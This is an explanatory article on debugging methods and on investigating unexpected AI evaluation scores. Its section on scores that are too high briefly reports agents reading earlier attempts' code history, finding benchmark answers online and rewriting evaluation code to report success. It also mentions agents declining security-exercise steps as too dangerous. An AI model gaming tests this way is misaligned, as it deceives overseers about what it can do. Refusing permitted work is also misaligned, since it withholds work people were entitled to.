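# Hypothesis-driven debugging and the investigation of unexpected AI evaluation failures

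## Debugging terms and what counts as an unexpected evaluation result

Debugging means finding out what makes a computer program misbehave and fixing it. Programmers do this in two broad ways. They can ask why the program misbehaves, by thinking of possible causes and checking them, or where the fault is, by narrowing down the code responsible. People who test artificial intelligence now face a similar job when a model gets an unexpected score on a set of tasks and they have to work out what happened. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe developers who watch a test score move by a few percentage points and have "no idea why it changed".

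### One small bug

Take a library catalogue whose search box misses books. A reader types "turing" and gets nothing, although the catalogue holds a biography with "Turing" in its title. One line of the program compares the typed word with the words of each title, and that line treats a capital T and a small t as different letters. (The bug elaborates an example that Alaboudi and LaToza (2020), in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, give of a search that fails because of a wrong string comparison, a string being a piece of text.)

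A **failure** is any observed result that differs from what someone intended or expected, here the empty result. The **fault** is the defect in the system that produces the failure, here a comparison that should ignore capitals but doesn't. The **fault location** is the place to which the programmer attributes the fault, such as line 48 of the search code, and **fault localisation** is any method that narrows down or ranks the places where a fault may lie. A **hypothesis**, or candidate cause, is a testable statement of why the failure happens, such as "the search misses titles because it treats capitals and small letters as different." The programmer can test that in a few seconds by typing "Turing" and seeing whether the biography appears.

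A hypothesis has to be specific enough to be wrong. When Alaboudi and LaToza judged hypotheses that programmers had written down, they rejected statements like "the defect is caused by a third party library" as too vague, but accepted the statement that the program passed an incorrect value to such a library. By that standard, "something is wrong with the text matching" is closer to a rough location and is not yet a hypothesis about the catalogue.

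Writers on software define debugging terms differently. "Bug" is the loosest term. In *Debugging*, a chapter of a software engineering textbook, Ko notes that people use it for incorrect code, for the misbehaviour when that code runs and for the trouble that follows in the world. Ko calls the incorrect code a defect and uses "fault" for a wrong state in a running program, such as a counter that is at 0 when it should start at 1. The glossary of the engineering society IEEE, which the Earth System Modeling Framework's *Testing Terminology* reproduces, instead applies "fault" to the code itself, defining it as "an incorrect step, process, or data definition in a computer program". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard 2004 reference by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault more broadly as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which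 is a wrong state of the system that may lead to a failure.

Under the IEEE definition, every fault is located in a program, whereas the wider definition covers whatever the investigator judges the cause to be, even if it lies outside the system. Avižienis and colleagues also recognize that a system can meet its specification and still fail because the specification did not properly describe the system's purpose. AI evaluations need the wider definition because a badly worded task can spoil a result as thoroughly as a coding error.

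They also point out that a fault can lie dormant. The catalogue works for readers who capitalise authors' names, so the bad comparison could go unnoticed for years until somebody typed a name in lower case.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies a rule to score the output. The system usually contains a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a small piece of text) at a time. An agent is a model that can use tools and act in several steps towards a goal, and evaluating one takes a fair amount of infrastructure.

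*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such arrangement in full. The **task set** was Cybench, 40 security exercises in which the agent has to break into something and find a hidden "flag". The **prompt**, the text the model receives at the start, described the work as solving cybersecurity tasks but didn't mention an evaluation. The **scaffold** is the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in several steps. Here it ran a loop in which the model reasoned, acted and read the result, with tools for running commands and Python programs. The **environment**, the world the agent acts on, was a sealed-off Linux machine. For the **model** settings, the researchers switched on reasoning mode and allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The **grader**, which can be a program, another model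 or a person, decides whether an answer counts as correct. This one checked whether the agent had submitted the right flag, and it allowed unlimited tries.

Each attempt produces a **transcript**, the full record of prompts, visible reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the **outcome**, the state of the environment when the agent stops. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation, so the evaluation result can depend on whether the grader checks the transcript or the outcome.

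The parts of an evaluation overlap in practice. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that some task sets come with their own scaffold, and that the model's instructions may come partly from the task set, partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that serves the model, so reconstructing what the agent saw can take some work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments, also warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them stores its numbers at lower precision or formats the conversation wrongly. A score therefore depends on all of these parts, and a change in any of them can change it.

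### Why a result is a rate

The catalogue search fails in the same way every time anyone types "turing". Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, stress that an agent, by contrast, may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next with nothing changed in between. This is partly because a model normally picks each token with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature.

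*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs of the same set-up. It paired three models with two scaffolds, ran each pairing at two temperatures, and repeated each of the twelve set-ups ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each set-up, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help, and one pairing still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. The paper attributes this to rounding in the arithmetic and to the way servers split up and batch their work. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and the small early difference then grew into a different approach to the problem.

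A given agent has some probability of success, *p*, on each task. If attempts are independent, the probability that *k* of them all succeed is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, which evaluators write as pass^k, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which they write as pass@k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds three times in four gets through three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. By the second formula, it succeeds at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five, so whether it "can do" the tasks depends on how many attempts one has in mind.

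A single failed attempt is weak evidence of a fault. It may reflect a real defect, an unlucky draw, a temporary condition in the environment or, as Huo and colleagues add, some mixture of these. A failure rate calls for investigation when it differs from the expected rate by more than chance would produce.

Consider an invented case. A new model solves 30 of 100 programming tasks where its predecessor solved 60, each model having tried every task once. If the attempts are independent, chance gives a score around 60 a standard deviation of at most √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9 tasks, and a score around 30 one of about 4.6. The difference between the two then has a standard deviation of at most 6.7 tasks. The observed gap is four and a half times that, so luck is not a serious explanation. Had the new model solved 57, luck would have been a perfectly good one, and anyone hunting for the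 fault might have been hunting for nothing. (Independence is an assumption, of course. Anthropic warns that a shared limit, such as too little memory, can make many attempts fail together.)

### Three kinds of unexpected result

The invented case is a **score that is too low**, which is also common in real evaluations. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench test. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because it required "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. With those problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Dubois and colleagues also got unexpectedly low scores in their security exercises. In the transcripts, they found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping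 halfway.

A **score that is too high** attracts less suspicion because it is usually welcome. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier attempts. Kirgis and colleagues collect bolder examples, including agents that found the answers to security exercises on blogs and agents that rewrote the evaluation code so it reported success.

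The remaining kind is a **behaviour nobody asked for**, which can occur with any score. Kirgis and colleagues cite customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. They also point out that a coding agent that makes a minor syntax error gets the same failing mark as one that deletes a whole branch of a project. Some surprises of this kind are welcome. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test counted it as a failure.

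A score can be "too low" or "too high" compared with what people expected or with what the model can really do, and the two can differ. In the invented case, the new model may really be worse at programming, which would make 30 the right score and only the expectation wrong. Or the predecessor may have been copying from leftover solutions, in which case the 60 is the score that needs explaining.

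### "Why" answers and "where" answers

An investigator of the invented case could come back with either sort of answer. These are some of the possibilities.

| Why did the score fall? | Where is the fault? |
|---|---|
| The new model writes its file edits in a format that the scaffold cannot read, so the edits never reach the files. | The scaffold function that reads edits |
| The new model saves its programs under sensible names, but the grader looks for one particular name. | The grader, or the task text that never gives the name |
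| The predecessor copied leftover solutions, and someone has since removed them. | The environment of the earlier run |
| The new model's training made it worse at long tasks. | Somewhere in the model, perhaps in no one place |

The unreadable edits are a dormant fault of the kind in the catalogue, because the scaffold worked as long as models wrote edits in the old format. The file-name problem resembles one that Anthropic describes from an audit of the Terminal-Bench test. That fault could be located equally well in the grader or in the task, since an engineer could fix it by loosening the grader or rewording the task. Where the engineer locates such a fault is therefore partly a decision about what to change.

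"Where" a failure occurred can also mean the step in an agent's transcript at which the run went wrong. For Huo and colleagues, failure analysis covers both why the agent failed and at what point failure became inevitable.

The two sorts of answer overlap considerably. An investigator who learns that the fault is in the function that reads edits will soon suspect a format problem, and would know to check that function if they had suspected the format first. Dubois and colleagues narrow the question of why an agent failed a coding challenge to whether missing tools were to blame, then search the transcripts for the error message "command not found". Their hypothesis is about a cause, and the evidence for it appears at a particular step.

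Still, a programmer can know where a fault is without knowing why the failure occurs, or the reverse. In Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, a programmer who had received fault locations reported being "still not sure how to fix the code", while one who had received candidate causes complained that they did not give the specific position. A "why" answer also predicts more than a location does. Lecture slides on debugging from Saarland University (2002) define a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. Someone who blames the edit format is therefore predicting that the score should rise if the scaffold is changed to read the new format and the tasks are rerun, whereas someone who says only that the problem is in the scaffold is predicting much less.

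Time is short in most investigations, so it matters whether to look first for the cause of a failure or its location. Alaboudi and LaToza found that candidate causes helped programmers more than fault locations did, which is some evidence for starting with causes in small programs. It is harder to say whether the same order suits someone facing 70 failed tasks and a new model, because a model that has become worse at long tasks may have no equivalent of the line number of the catalogue's fault.

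## How programmers form, test and drop hypotheses

A programmer who starts from causes thinks of hypotheses and finds out which are wrong. Working programmers seem to do this in a much less orderly way than textbooks describe, and researchers still disagree about how much of debugging is hypothesis testing.

### Scientific debugging on one bug

*Scientific Debugging*, a chapter of Andreas Zeller's textbook *Why Programs Fail*, adapts the scientific method to debugging. After observing a failure, the programmer forms a hypothesis about its cause that fits everything seen so far, uses it to make a prediction, and tests the prediction with an experiment. If the prediction holds, the programmer refines the hypothesis; otherwise, they look for another. They repeat this process until the hypothesis can't be refined further, at which point Zeller calls it a diagnosis.

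The worked example is a small program called `sample`, which should sort the numbers typed after its name. Given 11 and 14, it prints "0 11" instead of "11 14". Zeller needs four hypotheses to explain the wrong output.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Experiment | Observation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The program's list really does start with a zero, so the printing code is not to blame. | The first item is 0 just before printing. | Pause the program there and look. | It is 0. | Confirmed |
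| 2. The data are sound until the sorting function gets to work. | The function receives the list 11, 14 and a length of 2. | Pause at the start of the function and look. | The list is 11, 14, 0 and the length is 3. | Rejected |
| 3. The wrong length causes the failure. | With a length of 2, the program prints "11 14". | Pause, change the 3 to a 2 by hand and continue. | It prints "11 14". | Confirmed |
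| 4. The line that calls the sorting function passes a count that is one too high. | Subtracting 1 in that line cures the failure. | Edit the line, rebuild the program and run it. | It prints "11 14". | Confirmed |

The count was too high because it covered every word on the command line, including the program's own name. The sorting function therefore read one value past the end of the user's list. That value happened to be 0, which the function sorted to the front, and the program then printed the first two of the three numbers.

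The second hypothesis was wrong, but rejecting it narrowed the search considerably. The observation ruled out the sorting function, the obvious place to look in a program that sorts badly, and moved the search back to the code that called it. Zeller notes that this inference assumes the data go wrong in only one place. A sorting function that received bad data could also have a fault of its own.

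Hypotheses 1 and 2 concern where the data go wrong, which the programmer checks by looking. To test hypotheses 3 and 4, which concern the cause of the failure, the programmer changes one thing and runs the program again. Scientific debugging therefore answers "where" questions as well as "why" questions, and uses the locations to find the cause. Zeller accepts the cause only after showing that the failure occurs with the old count and disappears with the new one. Even that shows only that this failure is gone, since the program may contain other defects.

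Each new hypothesis has to include the earlier ones that passed, exclude the ones that failed and explain every observation to date. That is a lot to remember. Zeller compares debugging from memory to playing Mastermind, the code-guessing game, without the board that shows past guesses, and recommends a written logbook with the same columns as the table above. Simple bugs don't deserve the ceremony, so the advice is to think hard for ten minutes first and start the logbook if that fails. (The ten minutes are a rule of thumb, and the chapter offers no data for them.)

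Programmers have to come up with the hypotheses themselves, which Zeller calls the creative part of debugging. He says they can draw on the problem report, the code, the failing run, successful runs, and earlier hypotheses. An older technique called algorithmic debugging doesn't require the programmer to invent hypotheses. Instead, the programmer answers a tool's questions about whether each intermediate result is correct, and the tool traces the incorrect ones to a function that produces a wrong output from correct inputs. This takes four questions for a toy sorting program. In a large program, the programmer might have to judge whether four megabytes of data are correct, and Zeller adds that programmers prefer directing a tool to being directed by one.

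### Early laboratory studies

By the mid-1970s, psychologists had started to study how people actually debug. *Expertise in debugging computer programs* (Vessey, 1985) reports that in experiments John Gould published in 1975, some programmers began by examining the output for clues and others went straight to the code. Later researchers also cite Gould for finding that people debug a program faster when they have worked on it before.

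Vessey recorded sixteen professional programmers thinking aloud as they debugged a program, written in the business language COBOL, that printed a sales report. The program was supposed to reset a marker to "no" after printing a new branch or customer number. Vessey had deleted the line that did this, so numbers that belonged on one line of the report also appeared on every line after it. The programmers received the code, some input data, and both the correct and the incorrect report.

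Nine of the sixteen programmers stated hypotheses aloud, 19 in all. Only two of the 19 were that the marker caused the bug, and both came from the same person. All sixteen eventually made the right repair, so a programmer evidently doesn't have to state the correct hypothesis to find the bug. Some may have had it in mind without saying so, and Vessey did not count an insight as a hypothesis if it led directly to the repair.

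Nine of the 19 wrong hypotheses were that the program failed to clear the printed line before using it again. The available evidence already ruled this out, because the faulty report was correct up to the first change of branch or customer, and an uncleared line would have caused trouble earlier. The programmers had a hypothesis but skipped the step Zeller calls prediction. Vessey observes that they generally searched for the statement they thought was missing without asking what the report would look like if it were missing.

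Vessey also compared experts with novices. Vessey expected experts to work smoothly, without constantly changing activity, rechecking the problem or jumping around the program, and so classified the eight smoothest of the sixteen programmers as experts. The experts took 15 minutes 40 seconds on average, and the novices took 28 minutes 3 seconds. Managers' ratings, which mostly reflected length of service, agreed with this classification for only ten of the sixteen, and the fastest programmer had two weeks' experience. The comparison is somewhat circular because the same recordings supplied both the classification and the results, and Vessey acknowledges that nobody had tested the classification on other data.

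Experts' first guesses were no better than novices', but experts generally held theirs less firmly. Four programmers, all novices, were so sure of an early hypothesis that they didn't study the program or evaluate their proposed repair. Three of them missed signs that they were wrong, and two kept offering changes in the hope that the researcher would accept one. Experts who stated a hypothesis tended to keep reading and developing their understanding of the program, so they could still notice things that didn't fit. But two novices held their guesses just as loosely. Because the contrast rests on four people, it only suggests a pattern.

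Another novice found the error after about 13 and a half minutes, then spent 25 more minutes making sure. This programmer had found the right line but didn't understand the program well enough to see why it was the right one.

Katz and Anderson's 1987 experiments suggest the opposite. They studied students who knew the programming language Lisp reasonably well and whose errors were mostly slips, meaning mistakes they were unlikely to repeat. The hard part for these students was finding the faulty line, and once they had found it they could usually fix it. This is about the clearest early evidence for starting with where the bug is. But the result fits the kind of bug studied, because someone who knows the language will often recognise a slip on sight, so finding the line also reveals the cause. In Vessey's program the bug was a deleted line, so there was no faulty line to recognise.

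The students also searched their own programs differently from those of other students. This work led to an early model of debugging, which Starr and Storey (2025), in *Theory of Troubleshooting*, summarise as four steps: understand the system, test it, locate the error and fix it. They also report the psychologist David Gilmore's objection that programmers keep building their understanding of a system throughout debugging, rather than completing it before they start looking for the error.

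### Professionals in their own code

Laboratory studies of debugging use small programs that the participants did not write. Eisenstadt, in *"My hairiest bug" war stories*, complained that psychological studies tended to neglect programmers' own accounts of life "out there in the trenches". For *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed seven professional developers on eleven debugging tasks in code the developers had brought with them, then analysed recordings of six tasks by five more who stream their programming live. The 17 tasks took about 11 hours and ranged from a drop-down menu that would not reset to a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, in an operating system kernel of over a million lines. The seven thought aloud and treated the researcher as a new colleague. Li and Coblenz labelled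 what people said and did, and built their theory from the labels that kept recurring, a method called grounded theory.

The study divides debugging into four stages. On average, the developers spent 12% of their time reproducing the failure, 57% building a mental model of it, 13% writing a fix and 18% checking the fix. A task took an average of 1.65 rounds of fixing and checking, and in 9 of the 17 tasks the developer tried a fix and then went back to the mental model. The four unsolved tasks all ended at the mental-model stage.

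According to Li and Coblenz, a developer's mental model consists of what they believe they don't know and their speculations about what might be happening. None of the twelve developers stated a formal hypothesis. Their ideas were casual, and often too vague to test or too numerous to test one by one. One developer, working on a field that failed to fill in automatically, wondered about conflicting components, a bug in the submit step, a parser and a connection problem. The developer checked none of these directly, so as not to "jump to conclusions", and instead worked down through the program layer by layer from the web page. The cause was a piece of syntax, which was not among the developer's guesses.

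Li and Coblenz also argue that developers try to learn only as much of the code as they need to, a habit they call knowledge avoidance. The developer with the kernel deadlock knew less than 5% of that code and never opened a file to read a full implementation. The developer spent 52 minutes on bisection, which repeatedly halves the list of suspect changes to find the one that introduced the bug, 12 minutes looking for earlier fixes and 13 minutes reproducing the problem in isolation. The latest patch turned out to have fixed the bug already. Other developers asked a colleague, searched the web or had an AI model explain a passage. Nobody could read everything in a system as large as the kernel, although at least one textbook says to read the manuals thoroughly before starting.

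Koenemann (1991) had already found that twelve programmers with 4 to 15 years' experience studied only the parts of a program they considered relevant, and warned that such partial understanding could lead to misconceptions and errors. Li and Coblenz add that people do the same with bugs in their own working code.

Li and Coblenz's claim about hypotheses depends on what counts as one. One of the streamers, chasing an icon that failed to appear, guessed aloud that the program had not set the icon at a certain point, paused the program there, looked, and concluded that "the list has icons here". The streamer had formed a hypothesis, made a prediction from it, tested it by observation and rejected it, without using those terms. Li and Coblenz also describe developers as "generating and testing speculations". They saw no one state a hypothesis formally, which is a weaker finding than an absence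 of hypothesis testing. They also warn that people who think aloud tend to report what they are doing more than what they are planning, and that some may have reasoned silently.

Observers elsewhere have nevertheless seen little explicit testing. Li and Coblenz cite a 2025 experiment by Weber and colleagues, in which twelve people used virtual reality tools to debug the same slow database. The researchers classified behaviour in 15-second segments and found about three and a half hours of reading code (832 segments) and twenty minutes of stating and testing hypotheses (79 segments). All twelve worked on one unusual bug, so the ratio may be different for other bugs. The participants could also have used what they learned from this brief testing to decide which code to read.

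### Editing, running and looking around

In *Rethinking Debugging and Debuggers*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2021) labelled 3,544 activities in 30 hours of live-streamed programming. They found that developers who were debugging spent 41% of their time editing code, 29% running the program and only 15% navigating through code. Even when the bug came from a report, so the developer first had to find the relevant code, navigation took just 19%. They conclude that debugging is much more than fault localisation. The shares support that conclusion, though developers can also locate a fault by editing and running code.

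Editing took 41% of the time in Alaboudi and LaToza's study, while writing a fix took 13% in Li and Coblenz's, but the two studies classified developers' work differently. Adding a line to print a variable counts as editing in the first study and as building a mental model in the second. The counts of cycles suggest the same explanation. Alaboudi and LaToza found that developers edited and ran a program seven times on average before fixing a defect, while Li and Coblenz counted fewer than two attempted fixes per task. The developers and bugs differed, so subtracting one count from the other wouldn't give the number of experiments, but many of those seven edits were probably small experiments.

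### What developers say they do

Arab, Liang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How Developers Choose Debugging Strategies for Challenging Web Application Defects* that "hypothesis making is the baseline for debugging". They surveyed 35 people with web development experience and interviewed 16 experts who had at least eight years in the profession. The experts described starting with a hypothesis and switching strategies as they learned more. They might trace an error message back to its source, remove parts of the program until the failure went away, or follow the code forwards from a known state.

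Good hypotheses depended on knowing the code. One expert said a precise hypothesis requires being "very familiar with the code". In unfamiliar code, even the experts who called hypotheses their baseline typically read forwards first to learn how the program was put together, and formed hypotheses afterwards.

There are two reasons to discount the interviews a little. Arab and colleagues asked the experts to choose from a list of six strategies, with hypothesis testing at the top, and some experts struggled to remember their last difficult bug. In the earlier survey, people had written out their own step-by-step strategies, which fell into three groups, all about tracing a failure backwards or using the browser's debugging tools. Arab and colleagues added hypothesis testing to the list from previous research. The experts may still have answered accurately, but seeing hypothesis testing on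 the list could have influenced their choices.

*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) relies on a study by Siegmund and colleagues in which every developer, without any training in the method, roughly followed the pattern of forming a hypothesis and then verifying it. Li and Coblenz describe that study's evidence as interviews with eight professionals. In a related study that Starr and Storey review, developers found it difficult to explain their approach and called it either a simplified scientific process or intuition.

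Starr and Storey start earlier in the process, with the experience of being confused. They interviewed 27 professional developers and define troubleshooting as identifying, understanding and building a mental model of the cause of unexpected behaviour. They describe it as the thinking part of debugging, which puts a sustained load on attention and working memory and can wear people out when it goes on for long. In some models of debugging, a programmer loops through hypotheses until the fault turns up. Starr and Storey contrast these models with Vessey's experts, who often began without a hypothesis, prompted by a sense that the program was not doing what it should, and still did useful work. Because the interviews relied on developers' recollections, the resulting theory is better evidence of how troubleshooting feels than of how often programmers test hypotheses.

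### How both pictures can be true

Li and Coblenz suggest that developers in interviews and developers under observation are doing the same thing: they voice loose beliefs that resemble hypotheses, and later describe the process as hypothesis testing. This seems right but incomplete, since the definitions of a hypothesis also make the gap between the interviews and the observations look wider than it is. Alaboudi and LaToza require only a "verifiable speculation", and by that standard the streamer with the missing icon had a hypothesis. A vaguer belief such as "It's probably the back end" could easily become one after ten minutes of reading.

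Timing may explain the rest of the difference between what observers record and what developers remember. Early on, a programmer often doesn't know enough to form a testable hypothesis, and reads, runs and experiments with the program until a speculation becomes specific enough to check. The check itself can take seconds. An observer can therefore record an hour of reading and a minute of testing, while the developer remembers the idea that solved the problem. Nobody has followed the same developers through both a recorded session and a later interview to see whether their memories are selective in this way, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

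Experience can also let a programmer skip most of the process and start with a hypothesis. In the study by Li and Coblenz, one developer looked at an error that a junior colleague had failed to resolve, said "I have seen this error before", blamed mismatched library versions and found the fix with a web search. The whole task took 12 minutes.

Developers can produce hypotheses when asked. In a laboratory experiment, Alaboudi and LaToza asked developers for hypotheses at several stages. The developers came up with a median of two per defect, although the early ones were usually wrong. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done unprompted.

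### Letting go of a hypothesis

In the textbook, a failed prediction is enough to reject a hypothesis. Zeller rejected his second hypothesis after one look at the data. Real programmers may never get that far, because a speculation that predicts nothing can't be disproved. The rule can also fail when programmers have contrary evidence but don't treat it as evidence, as happened with the four stubborn novices in Vessey's study.

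A fix that doesn't work is harder to ignore. Failed fixes presumably account for many of the 9 tasks in which developers returned to their mental model, although Li and Coblenz don't report whether the developers then discarded their explanation or adjusted it. Developers can also drop speculations without testing them, as the developer with the self-filling field did with four.

Experts told Arab and colleagues that they change strategy for many reasons, including unfamiliar code, a missing error message, no access to the live system and a deadline. A developer who changes strategy may still hold the same hypothesis, and might even switch tools to keep pursuing a favourite one. Fatigue could also affect whether programmers drop a hypothesis. Starr and Storey cite research in which tired people find it harder to focus on relevant information, and developers told them of a kind of blindness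 that sets in. A tired programmer might therefore miss evidence against a bad hypothesis, though Starr and Storey did not test this.

Very few of these findings are quantitative. Vessey counted how many of sixteen programmers held on to their hypotheses while debugging a program with one deleted line. None of these studies measured how long programmers keep a wrong hypothesis, or how many contrary observations they need before dropping it. None tested whether keeping a logbook, as Zeller advises, helps them drop it sooner.

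Intermittent failures make the decision harder still. One respondent to the survey by Arab and colleagues had a program that gave the right result about half the time in some sessions and ten times out of ten in others. Removing code to see whether such a failure goes away proves little, since it may go away by itself. One of the experts thought hypothesis testing suited these bugs better, because a programmer can sometimes check the supposed cause in a run where the failure doesn't appear. Judging a hypothesis by whether the failure stops after a fix is riskier. If a failure occurs in half of all runs, independently each time, a fix that does nothing will pass its first trial half the time and three in a row one time in eight.

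## How fault localisation works and how much it helps people

A programmer with no hypothesis worth testing can still narrow down where the fault is. Much of that work is mechanical, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to automate it since the early 1980s. One of the first was program slicing, which Weiser introduced in 1981. A slice contains every statement that could affect the value of a chosen variable at a chosen point, so if that value is wrong, the fault should be in the slice. But Parnin and Orso note in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011) that slices of realistic programs are usually too large to be much use.

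### Scoring statements by the tests that run them

Spectrum-based localisation, the most studied family of methods, compares runs of the program. A tool runs all the tests, records which statements each test executes, and scores each statement. A statement scores highly if failing tests often execute it and passing tests rarely do. The tool then ranks the statements from most to least suspicious.

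One widely used score is called Ochiai. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, define it for a statement *s* as

S(*s*) = failed(*s*) / √(totalfailed × (failed(*s*) + passed(*s*)))

Here failed(*s*) and passed(*s*) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute statement *s*, and totalfailed is the total number of failing tests. Suppose a program has two failing tests and four passing ones.

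| Statement | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2/√(2 × 3) = 0.82 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1/√(2 × 1) = 0.71 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2/√(2 × 6) = 0.58 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A statement gets the top score of 1 only if every failing test runs it and no passing test does. Statement A comes close. Statement C also runs in both failing tests, but it is less suspicious because every passing test runs it too.

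The bad comparison in the library catalogue would be in the same position as C. The program compares words in every search, whether or not the reader's capitals match, so the faulty line would tie with every other line that all searches run. Smytzek and Zeller (2026) describe a similar case in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*. Their example program should return the middle one of three numbers, but for 2, 1 and 3 it returns 1. A spectrum-based tool ranks the faulty line and a correct line equally high. Every run that reaches the faulty line with the first number larger than the second fails, but a record of which lines ran doesn't include that condition, which largely explains why the program fails. Smytzek and Zeller plan to test whether adding such information to the scores improves the lists.

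Changing the formula helps much less. Pearson and colleagues compared Ochiai with three other formulas on 323 real faults and found no significant differences between them. All these formulas measure correlation, so correct code can score highly too. For example, the lines that print an error message may run only in failing tests. To find out whether suspicious code causes the failure, somebody has to change something and run the program again.

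### Bisection and delta debugging

Bisection is useful when a program used to work and now fails. Programmers save changes to their code, called commits, in a version-control system such as Git. Couder (2009), in *Fighting regressions with git bisect*, explains Git's command for finding the commit that introduced a failure. The programmer names an old version that works and a newer one that fails, then tests the version halfway between them. If that version fails, the faulty commit is in the older half of the range; if it works, the commit is in the newer half. The programmer repeats the process on that half until one commit remains.

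Each test halves the number of suspects, so searching a history of *n* commits takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* tests. A tutorial, *Git* (2024), gives 7 tests for 100 commits, 10 for 1,000 and 14 for 10,000. The search doesn't require understanding the code, so the developer with the kernel deadlock in Li and Coblenz's study could attempt it despite knowing so little about the kernel.

Bisection requires a version that worked. If the catalogue's comparison has been wrong since the first version, there is nothing to bisect. Bisection is also reliable only when a single change turned success into failure. If the failure appeared, went away and came back, the search will still end at one of the two commits that introduced it, but it may be the wrong one.

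The failure must be repeatable as well. Suppose faulty versions fail in only half of their runs, and five of the ten versions a programmer tests are faulty. With one run per version, the programmer has a 1 in 32 chance of seeing all five fail, and one mistake sends the rest of the search into the wrong half of the versions. Running each version ten times reduces the chance of missing a given faulty one to 1 in 1,024, but the search may then take 100 runs instead of 10.

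Zeller's delta debugging shrinks a failing input to the parts that cause the failure. It can also handle failures that occur only when several parts of the input are present together. Suppose the catalogue crashes when a librarian loads a file of eight records, because records 3 and 6 have the same identification number. Halving the file doesn't isolate the cause, because records 1 to 4 and records 5 to 8 each load without trouble.

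In Zeller's description, the algorithm splits the input into two parts and tests each alone. If one fails, the algorithm keeps that part, discards the rest and starts again. Otherwise it removes each part in turn and tests the remainder. If the remainder still fails, it discards the removed part. If no remainder fails, it doubles the number of parts and tries again. It stops when the parts are single elements and it can't remove any of them.

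Each half of the eight records loads on its own, and so does each quarter. But the file still crashes the program without records 1 and 2, so the algorithm discards them. It then discards records 7 and 8, then record 4, then record 5. That leaves records 3 and 6, and a person who looks at just those two has a good chance of noticing the number they share.

Delta debugging takes between log<sub>2</sub> *n* and *n*<sup>2</sup> + 3*n* tests to reduce a failing input of *n* elements. For 1,000 records, that is between about 10 tests and just over a million. The algorithm guarantees that removing any one of the remaining elements would make the failure disappear, although a smaller failing input might exist. Cleve and Zeller argue in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* that the same algorithm can also isolate the code changes or executed statements that cause a failure.

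Delta debugging needs an automatic test that recognises the failure and gives the same result every time. If the failure is intermittent, the program may pass a test by chance, and the algorithm then keeps material it could have discarded. A crash with a different cause could lead the algorithm to the wrong records.

### What happened when people used the tools

For a long time, researchers rarely checked whether any of this helped programmers. Parnin and Orso counted only a handful of studies of developers using debugging tools in the 30 years after Weiser introduced slicing. The studies had fewer than 100 participants in total, and most of the programs were trivial. Weiser and Lyle found no benefit from a slicing tool on a 100-line program. They found a benefit for some bugs when they switched to a 25-line program, narrowed the slices by comparing failing and passing tests, and printed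 them on paper. The most encouraging result came from the Whyline, a tool that lets a programmer click on something in the program's output, ask a question such as why a rectangle is blue, and see the statements responsible. In a study of 20 people and two real bugs in a 150,000-line program, those using the Whyline finished twice as fast as those using an ordinary debugger.

In their main experiment, Parnin and Orso gave 24 graduate students 30 minutes to fix each of two bugs. One was in a 2,400-line version of Tetris, in which a square block rose when the player tried to rotate it. The other was in NanoXML, a 4,400-line library for reading XML files. One group had a spectrum-based tool for the Tetris bug and ordinary tools for the NanoXML bug, and the other group had the reverse.

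On Tetris, students averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds with the tool and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. On NanoXML, they averaged 20:16 with it and 22:30 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The tool seemed to help the ten students who fixed both bugs: on Tetris, those with it took 8:51 and those without it took 14:28. But Parnin and Orso chose these ten by their performance on the same two tasks, so this is weak evidence that the tool suits experts.

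Parnin and Orso tested whether the fault's position in the list matters with another ten students. They moved the Tetris fault down from 7th place to 35th and the NanoXML fault up from 83rd to 16th for some of these students. The changes made no significant difference, and the students whose list ranked the NanoXML fault higher were slower. But with about five people in each group, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

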